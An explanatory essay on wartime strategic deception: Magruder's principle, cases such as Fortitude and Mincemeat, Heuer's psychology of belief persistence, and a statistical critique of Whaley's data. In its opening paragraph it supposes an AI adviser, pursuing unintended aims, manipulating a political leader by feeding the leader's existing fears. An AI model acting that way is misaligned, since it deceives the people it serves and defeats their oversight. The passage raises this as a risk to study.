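# Wartime deceptions that confirmed what the enemy already believed, and what they imply about AI advisers

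## What strategic deception is and how it works

In war, deceivers have generally found it easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already holds than to plant a new one. Military writers call this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general in the American Civil War, and several of the best-known deceptions of the twentieth century fit it. In 1941 Germany encouraged Stalin's expectation that Hitler would present demands before attacking. In 1944 the Allies encouraged Hitler's expectation of a landing at the Pas de Calais while they prepared to land in Normandy. Similarly, an AI system that advised a political leader while pursuing aims its developers did not intend might influence the leader more by feeding existing fears than by inventing new ones.

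Strategic deception affects the outcome of a war or a campaign, whereas tactical deception affects a single battle. Much of the vocabulary comes from a research group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, whose work the CIA supported. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, defined deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". They built this definition from narrower ideas. Cover means keeping a secret, for example with camouflage. Lying adds a falsehood to the secret, and a careful liar also arranges the surroundings to make the falsehood credible. Deception also requires a response from the target, so a lie that nobody believes does not count as deception.

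### The three goals

A deceiver wants to shape what the target believes so that the target acts in a way that benefits the deceiver. Daniel and colleagues objected that observers often call a deception successful as soon as the target believes the story. They thought success should be measured by how much the deceiver benefits.

The target of a deception can believe the story and still not act as the deceiver wants. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, an older field manual on deception, describes an example from East Africa in 1940 and 1941. The British general Archibald Wavell wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south so that they would move troops away from the north, where he intended to attack. The Italians believed the story, but they gave up ground in the south and reinforced the north.

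Military doctrine now puts the enemy's action first. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) requires planners to write the objective as something the enemy does or does not do, at a stated time and place. One model objective is to make the enemy hold his armoured reserve where it cannot affect the main attack for the first 36 hours. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) describes a similar sequence in the Marine Corps' newer doctrine, in which planners decide what the enemy should see, what he should think when he sees it, and what he should then do. The historian Charles Cruickshank, quoted in Bacon's *Second World War Deception*, had already included inaction in his definition of deception. This matters because deceivers often only want an enemy commander to leave his troops where they are.

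### From the deceiver to the target and back

Daniel and colleagues describe deception as a process involving decision-makers, planners and implementers. A decision-maker first approves the deception. In the Second World War, only the highest authorities could approve a plan as large as Bodyguard, the set of Allied deceptions that protected the Normandy landings. They had little time for detail, so small groups of planners, including the London Controlling Section in Britain, worked out the story that the enemy should believe. Implementers then borrowed regular servicemen to send false radio traffic, put up camouflage and simulate camps and troop movements.

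The story reaches the target through channels, in pieces called signals. A channel is any route by which information gets to the target, such as a newspaper, a reconnaissance satellite, a radio intercept, a diplomat or a spy. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception, Counterdeception*, also lists officials' statements, leaks to journalists and double agents, who are spies that one side believes are its own but the other side controls.

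Suppose a navy wants to hide an upcoming amphibious attack. A newspaper reports that the expected commander is somewhere else. Military radio traffic drops. Ships in harbour unload cargo, when a fleet about to sail would normally be loading it. None of these signals proves much on its own, but an analyst who sees them all may well conclude that no attack is near.

On the target's side, channel monitors collect the signals by listening to the radio, reading the press and handling agents. Analysts compare these signals and judge what they indicate. Gatekeepers in the intelligence agencies and command staffs decide which reports go further up. The leader then makes the decision the deceiver wants to influence. The U.S. Army stresses that the target is the person with the authority to give the order, and that the enemy's intelligence service is normally a route to that person. Planners must also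 allow time for a signal to reach the leader, because the deception doesn't help them if the leader learns of the false threat only after the real attack has succeeded.

Signals can fail at every stage. Some never arrive, because the sender was inept or nobody was listening. Others arrive garbled, and analysts may misread or dismiss those that arrive intact. The deceiver also cannot block all accurate information, so his story has to compete with it and with everything else that needs a leader's attention.

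Daniel and colleagues concluded from their historical cases that deceptions usually bring some advantage, even though they can fail in many ways. Intelligence services are already searching hard for signs of what the enemy intends, and the deceiver supplies such signs. If a signal is plausible and bears on something the target worries about, somebody will at least consider it.

The last part of the model is feedback, meaning any information that shows the deceiver what the target believes. With it, the deceiver can drop a story the target is starting to doubt or prolong one that is working. The best feedback comes from secret sources. Ultra, the Allied intelligence from decrypted German communications, showed British deceivers how Hitler and his staff were reacting. The British also controlled Germany's agents in England, and the questions German intelligence sent those agents showed what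 worried the Germans. A deceiver can also use such feedback to learn which existing beliefs to strengthen.

Watching the target's reactions can also mislead the deceiver. Before D-Day the Allies simulated a threat to Norway, and Ultra disclosed no major movement of German troops out of the country. The deceivers took this as proof of success. According to the U.S. Army's older manual, they were wrong, and Hitler kept his forces there because he regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny". The troops would have stayed whether or not he believed the false story, so their staying was poor evidence that he believed it. A target who discovers that an enemy is watching his reactions can also begin to stage them to deceive that enemy.

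### Misleading and ambiguity-increasing deception

A misleading deception, or M-type, makes the target more certain of one particular falsehood. Germany's deception of Stalin in 1941 is the standard example. The historian Barton Whaley, whom Daniel and colleagues quote, wrote that it left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

An ambiguity-increasing deception, or A-type, leaves the target unsure which of several possibilities is true. Much of Bodyguard worked this way. The Allies threatened Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean so that Germany would keep troops in many places at once.

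The U.S. Army's older manual uses a game to explain the difference between confusing an enemy and misleading him. An attacker can strike at one of two places, and the defender can guard only one. If the defender has to guess, the attacker has a 1/2 chance of finding his chosen place unguarded. If the attacker can make a third place look equally likely, the chance rises to 2/3. With *n* equally believable places it is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. A fully successful misleading deception makes the chance 1 with only two places, because the defender confidently guards the wrong one.

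A deceiver can simulate only so many threats before the enemy stops believing in them. The planners of the deception that covered the 1943 invasion of Sicily dropped simulated threats to northern and western France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa. They feared that so many threats would strain German belief, and that the Germans might guess the truth if Sicily were almost the only place not threatened.

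Real cases fall somewhere between complete conviction and complete confusion, since prudent commanders rarely stake everything on one forecast. Daniel and colleagues put the deception of Stalin close to complete conviction, and Fortitude South, the Allied deception about Calais, about three-quarters of the way towards it just before D-Day. Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure the main attack would come at Calais, but they spread their forces from Belgium to Cherbourg. A misleading deception can also weaken into an ambiguous one if the target delays the choice the deceiver wants him to make.

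### Magruder's principle

According to the U.S. Army's current version of the principle, it is generally easier to get a target to keep an existing belief than to change it.

The name goes back to April 1862, when the Union general George B. McClellan was advancing on Richmond, the Confederate capital. His gathering army outnumbered the 11,000 Confederates in front of him by about ten to one. Their commander, John B. Magruder, paraded his men back and forth behind their defences to make the force look much larger. McClellan already feared that he was outnumbered, and the American Battlefield Trust's *Yorktown* describes how Allan Pinkerton, a former detective, supported that fear with reports of up to three times as many Confederates as were there. McClellan halted and prepared a siege. While he brought up heavy guns, another Confederate general arrived with an army of 40,000. The Confederates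 then slipped away in the night, just before the bombardment McClellan had planned for 4 May.

The National Park Service's *John B. Magruder* credits the general's ruses with convincing McClellan that the opposing army was much larger than it was. But Pinkerton's figures also encouraged that belief, and nobody can say how long McClellan would have waited without Magruder's parades.

Magruder staged a second display on 27 June, south of the Chickahominy River, while Robert E. Lee attacked on the north bank with most of the Confederate army. History of War's *Battle of Gaines’s Mill, 27 June 1862* gives Magruder 27,000 men against 69,000. McClellan made no move on Richmond, and Encyclopedia Virginia's *Seven Days’ Battles* records little action on the south bank. Burton's *The Battle of Gaines' Mill* says McClellan was convinced that the Confederates substantially outnumbered him, and dates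 his decision to retreat to 26 June, so the display the next day cannot have caused it. At most, the display helped to keep McClellan believing what he already believed, which is all the principle requires.

The historian Ronald Lewin, who wrote about Ultra, later used Magruder's name for the maxim. The Army now teaches it in a list of maxims that comes from a 1981 CIA paper, *Deception Maxims*. Experienced deceivers had not always written it down. Daniel and colleagues compared two sets of lessons from the Second World War, one by a planner at the Allied supreme headquarters in September 1944 and the other by the German general Hans von Greiffenberg six years later. Both men called for secrecy, central coordination and a plausible story, but neither advised deceivers to use what the enemy already believed. The omission puzzled Daniel and colleagues, who had found that many more successful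 deceptions played on a target's expectations than reversed them. Their finding shows how successful deceivers usually worked, but it does not by itself show that playing on expectations succeeds more often than trying to reverse them.

Writers sometimes merge the principle of exploiting what the target already believes with misleading deception, which makes the target certain of a falsehood. The U.S. Army, for instance, defines "ambiguity-decreasing" deception as exploiting the target's existing beliefs. It is better to keep the two separate, because a deceiver can also make someone certain of a falsehood that is new to him. Operation Mincemeat, in which the British used a corpse to plant false invasion plans on the Germans in 1943, involved both. The Allies intended to land in Sicily, where the Germans expected them, so the planners had to draw attention away from a correct belief. They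 could do so partly by playing on another belief, Hitler's long-standing fear of a landing in the Balkans.

A deceiver may also create an expectation and exploit it later. By the U.S. Army's count, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973, which accustomed the Israelis to false alarms.

Deceptions that confirm a belief are especially hard to evaluate, because the target might have kept the belief anyway. Daniel and colleagues conceded that in such cases "one cannot know for sure". Roger Hesketh, who helped carry out Fortitude and later wrote a report on it, illustrated the problem with Aesop's fable of the fly that sat on the axle of a chariot and took credit for the dust.

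### The main cases

In four of the five cases below, the deceiver wanted the enemy to leave its forces as they were. In the other, Mincemeat, the deceiver mainly wanted the enemy to move troops.

| Case and date | Deceiver | Target | Prior belief | False story | Action or inaction the deceiver wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Germany | Stalin | Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking | The troops in the east were on an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and demands would come before any attack | Do not bring Soviet forces to full readiness |
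| Mincemeat, spring 1943 | Britain | Hitler and the German high command | Sicily was the obvious next objective, but a Balkan landing was a serious danger | The Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia | Send forces to places other than Sicily |
| Fortitude South, 1944 | Britain and the United States | Hitler and his commanders in the west | The main landing would come at the Pas de Calais | Normandy was a preliminary to a larger landing at Calais | Keep strong forces near Calais |
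| Bagration, June 1944 | Soviet Union | Hitler and the German army high command | The main Soviet summer offensive would come in the south | Soviet forces were massing in the south and standing on the defensive in Belorussia | Keep armoured reserves in the south |
| Attack on Israel, October 1973 | Egypt and Syria | Israel's leaders, through military intelligence | Egypt would not fight without certain weapons, nor Syria without Egypt | The troop movements were routine exercises | Do not call up the reserves |

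## Why people believe what they already expect

Magruder's principle depends on the claim that people fit new information into their existing beliefs and revise those beliefs too little. The political scientist Robert Jervis gathered historical examples of leaders doing this in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Richards Heuer, who belonged to the research group at the Naval Postgraduate School, combined Jervis's work with laboratory psychology. He concluded that deceptions which reinforce a target's beliefs "seldom fail", because the target explains away leaks and contrary reports that might have exposed the deception.

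Heuer began with Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. Simon argued that the world is too complex for the human mind, so people build a simplified model and behave rationally within it. An intelligence analyst needs such a model to decide which reports matter, but his working conditions make its errors hard to correct. His evidence is ambiguous and arrives in small pieces, and no single piece may be enough to change his mind. Policymakers want an explanation within two or three days of an event. Once he has written one down, he and his organisation have a stake in defending it. Jervis, whom Heuer quotes in his chapter for Daniel and colleagues, thought people resist new information most when it is ambiguous, when they feel confident, and when they have committed to a view.

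In the same chapter, Heuer argues that people see what they expect much more than what they want, and he doubts that wishful thinking exists as a separate tendency. That would explain why a deceiver can use a fear as easily as a hope. For example, McClellan expected to be outnumbered outside Richmond even though he didn't want to be.

### Blurred pictures and red spades

Some of Heuer's evidence came from experiments on vision. In one, psychologists flashed playing cards on a screen, including trick cards such as red spades and black hearts. People recognised the normal cards faster and more accurately. They got better at recognising the trick cards once they knew about them, but never as quick or as accurate as they were with normal cards. Another experiment used a series of drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. People who started at the man's end kept seeing a man well after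 a newcomer would have seen a woman, and those who started at the other end likewise kept seeing a woman.

Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1964. They projected eight colour slides of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant. Each slide began at one of three levels of blur and came into focus over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. They stopped while the picture was still somewhat blurred and asked viewers what they saw. The more blurred the picture started, the fewer people recognised it at the end, although everyone finished with the same image. In a further test, people who watched pictures sharpen were far worse at recognising them than people who watched them blur.

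Bruner and Potter proposed that viewers make an early guess and keep it until something plainly contradicts it. Heuer thought the same happens to intelligence analysts, who follow a crisis from the stage when the evidence is least clear. A policymaker who comes to the problem later, with better information, may see it more clearly.

*Object Recognition’s Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) replicated the effect with 40 students, who saw line drawings at up to five levels of blur. Students who began with a blurrier version recognised fewer of the drawings. In a later experiment, the effect persisted across gaps of up to 105 seconds, during which the students looked at other pictures. It was much weaker when the experimenters degraded the drawings into coarse black squares.

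There is less support for Bruner and Potter's explanation. If people were clinging to wrong guesses, students who had not guessed should have done better on the next picture, but they got it right 43% of the time, compared with 44% after a wrong guess. In earlier experiments, telling viewers after each picture whether they were right did not remove the delay. Rohrlich and colleagues think that blur leads the visual system to group the parts of a picture wrongly. Many students, for instance, saw a drawing of two suitcases as a camera. Reading reports about troop movements is quite different from identifying blurred pictures, so these experiments are better as an analogy for Heuer's argument than as evidence for it.

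### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports experiments with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then admitted that they had assigned these results at random. Even so, participants who had been told they did well went on rating their own ability higher than those who had been told they did badly. People who had only watched also kept the false impression.

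Heuer thought the participants kept the belief because they had come up with their own explanations for their scores. One woman attributed her success to her empathy and to having read a novelist who killed himself. After the experimenters withdrew her score, she still had what seemed a good reason to think she was talented. In 1980, Anderson, Lepper and Ross extended the finding to beliefs about the world. Their participants read invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Many kept the belief after learning that the cases were fictitious, and working out a reason for the supposed link seemed to make the belief more likely to persist.

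Heuer concluded from this that a double agent's reports could keep influencing the enemy even after the enemy discovered who controlled him. He also described how British intelligence tried to expose one of its own double agents to the Germans so that they would trust the others more. The Germans kept believing in the agent no matter how blatantly he gave himself away.

More recent work suggests that false impressions can often be corrected. There was a hint of this in the 1975 study. As Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out, the false impression survived a standard debriefing, in which the experimenters said only that the scores were random. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how such impressions persist, worked better. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), researchers debriefed people after an experiment that had planted memories of an event that never happened. Belief in the event fell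 from 52% of participants to 6.8%, and was still only 8% among those who answered a questionnaire three days later. *Debriefing works* (2023) reports a similar result for invented news stories. A week after a detailed debriefing, participants found the stories they had seen before less believable than new invented ones. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found only mixed evidence that retracted misinformation continues to influence impressions of other people.

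So people can keep a belief after the evidence for it is discredited, but a good correction usually removes most of this effect. Wartime intelligence services seldom get such a correction. The experimenters knew the truth and could say exactly what was false. An officer who learns that the enemy controls his agent doesn't know which reports were false, because controlled agents also send true information. Heuer noted that the officer can tell himself the reports were accurate anyway, or doubt the warning that the agent is controlled.

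### Why more information may not help

An unsure target can collect more information, but Heuer warned that this usually makes people much more confident without making them more accurate. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic, eight experienced horse-racing handicappers forecast the results of past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about the horses. On average they were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5, but their confidence rose steadily. In three further studies published in 2008, Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie also found that extra information raised confidence more than accuracy.

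This tendency has exceptions, as Heuer recognised. A captured copy of the real invasion plan would improve the forecast of any analyst who believed it. The danger is that an analyst will take information that fits several explanations as support for the one he already prefers.

Intelligence officers were overconfident even without extra information. Heuer's chapter reports a test in which almost 1,000 analysts and managers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency answered general-knowledge questions from an almanac and stated how sure they were of each answer. The median analyst was right 76% of the time when 100% sure, and 63% of the time when 90% sure. The questions were unrelated to intelligence, so the test doesn't measure how often the analysts' official forecasts were wrong, but it does suggest that a target's certainty is a poor guide to whether he is right.

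People also trust a little consistent evidence more than a larger, more mixed body of it. In one experiment, participants predicted a student's class standing from either a single B or an A and a C. Their predictions were almost the same in both cases, but they felt far more confident when they saw the single B. People also overlook missing evidence. Experimenters showed car mechanics a chart of reasons why a car might not start, with three of its main branches left out. The mechanics raised their estimate for the category "other problems" by only half as much as the missing causes warranted. A deceiver can therefore do well with a few reports that agree, as long as he keeps contradictory ones from the target.

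People also revise numerical estimates too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, participants started with a percentage drawn at random from a bowl and adjusted it to estimate the share of Americans aged 55 or over. Those who started with a high number gave higher estimates than those who started with a low one. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 groups of participants, clearly reproduced the effect.

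Heuer admitted that generalising from laboratory experiments to governments is risky. He had repeated several of them with intelligence analysts, but only as small classroom demonstrations, and he did not publish the results.

### A worked example

Magruder's principle can hold without any of these biases. Much of it follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

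Suppose an attacker will land at one of two places, the real site or the false one. A commander thinks the false site is four times as likely, so his odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. He then receives accurate evidence that is four times as probable if the real site is the target as it is if the false site is. That number, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. He divides his odds by 4, which leaves them at 1 to 1. The deceiver then sends him a planted report that he judges three times as probable if the false site is the target. He multiplies his odds by 3, which brings them back up to 3 to 1, or 75%.

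A sceptical commander starts with odds of only 1 to 9 in favour of the false site, and the same accurate evidence lowers them to 1 to 36. The deceiver now needs four planted reports to bring him past even odds.

| Stage | Confident commander: odds on the false site | Sceptical commander: odds on the false site |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 9 (10%) |
| After the accurate evidence | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 36 (3%) |
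| After one planted report | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1 to 12 (8%) |
| After two | 9 to 1 (90%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| After three | 27 to 1 (96%) | 3 to 4 (43%) |
| After four | 81 to 1 (99%) | 9 to 4 (69%) |

Both commanders reason correctly from the evidence they have, and each planted report multiplies their odds by the same factor. The sceptical commander needs more reports because he starts with lower odds. If he realises that all four reports come from one agent, or from agents who share a source, he should give them much less weight than four independent reports.

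If the confident commander underrates evidence he doesn't expect, and treats the accurate evidence as having a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, his odds fall only to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. He still expects the attack at the false site, although nobody has deceived him. If a planted report then raises his odds to 8 to 1, a historian who finds it in the archives may well conclude that it caused his mistake.

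The same bias would protect the sceptical commander. If he gave each planted report a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the deceiver would need nine reports instead of four.

A commander should also allow for the possibility that a report is a plant. Suppose a genuine agent would send a certain report 60% of the time if the false site were the target and 20% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 3. An agent under enemy control would send it 60% of the time in either case. If the commander thinks there is an even chance that the enemy controls the agent, the 20% rises to 40% and the ratio falls to 1.5. Heuer found that people seldom reason this way. They tend to judge a source either reliable or unreliable, and then treat a reliable source's reports as certain.

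A firm belief can survive contrary evidence under Bayes' rule, so persistence is not always a mistake. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin makes a similar point about experiments in which participants read research on both sides of an issue. In Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Conflicting Evidence*, she says she might not change her own mind after reading two studies with opposing results. In the terms of the example, a ratio of 4 in each direction leaves the odds unchanged. *How beliefs persist amid controversy* (2025) describes a survey of 1,250 people on 96 issues, in which most participants kept their beliefs even after learning that far more people disagreed than they had thought. The survey shows how common persistence is but not how much of it is irrational, because other people's disagreement may be weak evidence.

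Under Bayes' rule, the order in which independent reports arrive does not affect the final odds, but people in the experiments gave more weight to what they learned early. Heuer therefore advised a deceiver who has to change a target's mind to start with strong, obvious evidence and follow it quickly with supporting reports. If the deceiver saves the dramatic evidence for last, the target may already have ignored or forgotten the smaller clues.

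### Misleading or confusing the enemy

A deceiver can misdirect an enemy by reinforcing what he already believes, or try to leave him unsure. The CIA's 1981 paper on deception maxims compares these options using a game in which the defender can guard only one site. The Army's older manual uses the same game.

In the game, misleading the defender seems better than confusing him, but only if the deception works. Suppose it sometimes fails so badly that the defender guards the real site. With three believable sites, confusion gives the attacker a 2/3 chance of success, so misleading the defender is better only if it fails less than a third of the time. With five, it has to fail less than a fifth of the time. An attacker who can make many threats believable therefore has less reason to rely on one false story. He has more reason to do so if his enemy already favours the wrong site, since the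 worked example suggests that the deception is then less likely to fail.

Real defenders can also divide their forces. In the game, a defender who is 75% sure of the false site guards it as fully as one who is 99% sure. A real commander who is 75% sure will probably keep a reserve for the other possibility, so the deceiver still gains by making him surer. Confusion can help the deceiver in other ways, because an uncertain commander may spread his troops thinly or decide too late. Barton Whaley treated misdirection as the better aim because he was interested in how deception produces surprise. Daniel and colleagues disagreed, suggesting that confusion might serve a deceiver equally well.

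In a 2019 manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the U.S. Army advises planners to choose a type of deception that suits the target's character. It recommends confusing indecisive commanders who avoid risk and, for strong-minded commanders who accept more risk, reinforcing what they already believe.

This is plausible. An indecisive man may well respond to a new possibility by waiting, and a strong-minded one may act on a belief without keeping much in reserve. But the CIA's researchers knew of no data comparing the two types of deception, or showing which type suits which kind of person. A proper test would try both types of deception against both kinds of commander. Someone would also have to judge each commander's character before the result was known, because it is easy to call a general strong-minded after he has acted confidently on a false belief.

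The familiar cases don't fit the Army's rule neatly. McClellan was cautious, yet Magruder deceived him by confirming what he already believed. Stalin fits better, because he was strong-minded and the Germans made him more certain. The Allies used both types of deception on Hitler in 1944, encouraging his belief in a landing at Calais while also threatening Norway and the Balkans.

The rule also treats a commander's temperament and the strength of his belief about the question at hand as the same thing, though the worked example separates them. A cautious commander can be quite certain that the enemy outnumbers him. A deceiver can probably learn more from the target's belief, and from what he is likely to do if he becomes surer of it, than from his temperament. Magruder wanted McClellan to wait, and a cautious general who believes he is outnumbered is likely to do that.

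A target's job also affects what he expects. Heuer pointed out that officers on watch for an attack tend to overestimate the chance of one, because they have spent so long imagining it. That makes it very hard to persuade them that nothing is happening. He suggested provoking them into several false alarms first, so that they come to expect the next alarm to be false too.

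## What the counts of past deceptions show

Writers on deception have counted past cases to learn how often deceivers succeed in real wars by exploiting what the enemy expects. Experiments can suggest why people cling to their expectations, but they can't measure that success rate. Heuer relied on historical data as well as psychology when he concluded that deceptions of this kind seldom fail. Most of the figures come from one historian's files.

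### How Whaley chose his cases

In *Stratagem* (1969), Whaley examined 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. The main group was 68 large operations in which he found strategic surprise, strategic deception or both, a list he believed was nearly complete. He added 47 smaller, tactical operations as examples. He chose the other 53 because he had specific evidence that they involved neither surprise nor deception.

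He defined surprise as a sudden military action that the victim did not predict, and deception as an act by the attacker intended to mislead. His definition of deception includes attempts that fooled nobody, which Daniel and colleagues would have excluded. Without such cases, the file would contain no failures to compare with the successes.

| | Strategic operations | Tactical operations |
|---|---|---|
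| Surprise and deception | 49 | 25 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |

The table leaves out one strategic case, the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which Whaley added too late to include. Attackers who tried deception achieved surprise in 49 of 56 strategic operations and 25 of 28 tactical ones, nearly nine times in ten at both levels. Whaley found some warning in every case and attributed at most 4 of the 61 strategic surprises to the attacker's security measures alone. He concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, even against victims who are skilled deceivers themselves.

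These figures cannot show how much deception improves an attacker's chances, because Whaley decided how many battles without surprise or deception to include. If he had included 100 instead of 53, attackers who did not use deception would seem to have achieved surprise less often.

In 1979 Whaley enlarged the file to 232 battles in 20 wars, ending with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

### The test of Magruder's principle

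In 1980, researchers working for the CIA, including Whaley, used the larger file to test Magruder's principle. They found 131 deceptions and judged that 110 of them (84%) had built on something the target already believed. The U.S. Army later cited this figure in its older manual as evidence that deception planners believed in the principle.

To learn whether this worked better than going against a belief, one has to compare the results.

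| | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the target's preconception | 106 | 4 | 110 | 96% |
| Went against it | 17 | 4 | 21 | 81% |
| Total | 123 | 8 | 131 | 94% |

The difference supports Magruder's principle. If the table is roughly right, deceptions that contradicted an enemy's beliefs were riskier than those that confirmed them, but they still achieved surprise about four times in five.

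The researchers tested the difference with a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if preconceptions had no effect. They reported a value of 4.86, which corresponds to a probability, or p-value, of about 0.03 that chance alone would produce a gap this large. The chi-square value includes a standard correction for small numbers, without which it would be 7.30.

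Even with the correction, the chi-square test is a poor fit for this table, because only eight deceptions failed to produce surprise. If preconceptions made no difference, the expected number of failures among the deceptions that went against a preconception would be 8 × 21/131, or about 1.3. By a common rule of thumb, the test becomes unreliable when an expected count falls below five.

Fisher's exact test avoids this problem. If the eight failures were scattered at random among the 131 deceptions, at least four would land among the 21 that went against a preconception about 2.3% of the time. The exact p-value is about 0.02, so the small numbers alone are not enough reason to dismiss the result.

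But the result depends on how the researchers classified a few failures. The next table shows how it would change if they misclassified one or two.

| Change to the data | Surprise when built on the preconception | Surprise when against it | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 of 110 (96%) | 17 of 21 (81%) | 0.02 |
| One failure against a preconception really built on it | 106 of 111 (95%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 0.10 |
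| Two failures against a preconception really built on it | 106 of 112 (95%) | 17 of 19 (89%) | 0.33 |
| One failure against a preconception really achieved surprise | 106 of 110 (96%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0.08 |
| One failure built on a preconception really went against it | 106 of 109 (97%) | 17 of 22 (77%) | 0.003 |

Moving a single failure from one group to the other can raise the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05, and moving two can remove most of the gap between the groups. An error in the other direction would make the evidence look much stronger. Misclassifying a success matters far less. Mincemeat could reasonably go in either group, since it played on one German belief and went against another, but moving one such success from the first group to the second changes the p-value only from 0.023 to 0.027.

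In 1969 Whaley had deliberately avoided statistical tests of this sort because they usually assume a random sample. He had tried to collect every strategic case and had chosen the others by hand, so he reported only counts and percentages. He warned readers to be very cautious about applying them to other periods.

The cases are also not independent. Whaley's original list counts the German offensive of 10 May 1940 three times, as separate attacks on the Netherlands, Belgium and France. The invasions of Denmark and Norway, which both began on 9 April 1940, count as two more cases. Of the 67 strategic cases in his main tables, 40 come from the Second World War, when the same few staffs repeatedly planned deceptions against the same enemies. The 131 deceptions therefore provide less information than 131 unrelated ones would.

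### How the cases were found and judged

Only six of Whaley's cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the work, he began looking closely for deception, even faint hints of it, whenever a source reported surprise. This was a sensible way to find deceptions that historians had missed, but it meant that he searched hardest where the attacker had succeeded. He was much less likely to notice a false rumour that the enemy ignored before an attack that surprised nobody.

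Unrecorded failures could change the comparison considerably, but nobody knows in which direction. If 21 failed deceptions that built on a preconception had left no trace, the true success rate for that group would be 106 out of 131, or 81%, the same as for the other group. If most of the unrecorded failures had gone against a preconception, the real gap would be wider than in the table.

Historians also knew the outcome when they judged what the target had believed. If an attack surprised a commander, he was evidently expecting something else, and a historian could easily conclude that the deception had matched his expectations. If the attack did not surprise him, the historian had less reason to look for a mistaken belief. This could have made the principle look more successful than it was. A fairer method would have one group of researchers judge the target's beliefs, using only documents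 from before the attack, and another group judge the outcome.

The deceivers who went against a preconception may also have had harder tasks. Heuer noted that the military situation sometimes forces this choice, as when geography makes the real objective obvious. The Allies faced this problem before invading Sicily. A commander who can attack somewhere unexpected will probably do so, and his deceivers then only have to confirm the enemy's mistaken belief. Some of the gap between 96% and 81% may therefore come from better opportunities for surprise rather than from the deception itself.

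Some targets would have made the mistake without help. Whaley's original file contains 11 strategic surprises in which he found no deception, and he counted preconceptions as a separate cause of surprise. So deception may not have caused the surprise in all 106 successes. It is harder to attribute the target's mistake to his initial beliefs in the 17 successes against a preconception.

### Surprise and benefit

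The table counts cases of surprise, but surprise does not always help the deceiver. In East Africa, the Italians believed Wavell's false story but responded by moving their troops where he did not want them, which a count of surprises would not show.

Surprise tends to go with success in battle. Whaley compared casualties on the two sides in 138 operations. The defender lost on average 14.5 men for every man the attacker lost when the attacker achieved surprise, and 1.7 when the attacker did not. A few lopsided battles account for much of this difference. After Whaley removed roughly the most extreme tenth of the cases, the ratios fell to 5.3 and 1.1.

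That is still a large advantage, though some of it may have other causes. An army that can arrange a surprise attack may also be stronger or better led, and Whaley thought separating these factors would take a more detailed study. His comparison also doesn't show whether deceptions that confirmed a belief brought a bigger advantage than those that changed one.

His measure of surprise was also rough. He wrote in 2007 that he had never been comfortable with it, because surprise is a matter of degree and both sides in a battle probably meet something unexpected. The file has only eight failures, so his choice of how much surprise was enough could easily affect the result.

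### False alarms

The CIA analysis also found that surprise followed in 92% of cases with earlier false alarms and 67% of cases without them, which is some evidence that false alarms help an attacker.

The U.S. Army's older manual misreports this comparison. It gives a 67% success rate for deceptions without false alarms, and it reports that all 23 deceptions with false alarms succeeded. But if 123 of the 131 deceptions produced surprise, then 100 of the 108 without false alarms succeeded, or 93%. The 67% must therefore include battles in which nobody attempted deception.

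Among the deceptions, then, the success rate was 100% with false alarms and 93% without them. If false alarms had no effect, a random group of 23 deceptions would still include none of the eight failures about one time in five. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that false alarms help.

A false alarm doesn't have to be a trick, either. In his earlier file Whaley found 20 operations with previous false alarms, and 17 of them achieved surprise. In at least five of those 17 (the German attacks on Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and the Soviet Union), some of the early warnings were accurate when sent, but Germany then postponed the attack. About 44% of the operations for which Whaley could compare dates began late. Postponements damaged the reputations of good sources, including the Soviet spy Richard Sorge, shortly before those sources gave their final, correct warnings.

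### Ten captured plans

Whaley also collected ten cases in which one side obtained what seemed to be the other's plans. The recipients believed all five of the plans that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine. They judged only one of the ten correctly, whereas tossing a coin would have averaged five.

The U.S. Army's older manual describes an example of each mistake. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft lost its way and landed near Malines in Belgium. The officers tried and failed to burn their copies of the plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands. The Belgians thought the papers were a deception because they did not believe the Germans could be so careless. In North Africa, the British printed a false map showing difficult ground on a route around the ridge at Alam el Halfa. They left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture, and the Germans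 attacked towards the ridge, over ground that was in fact rough.

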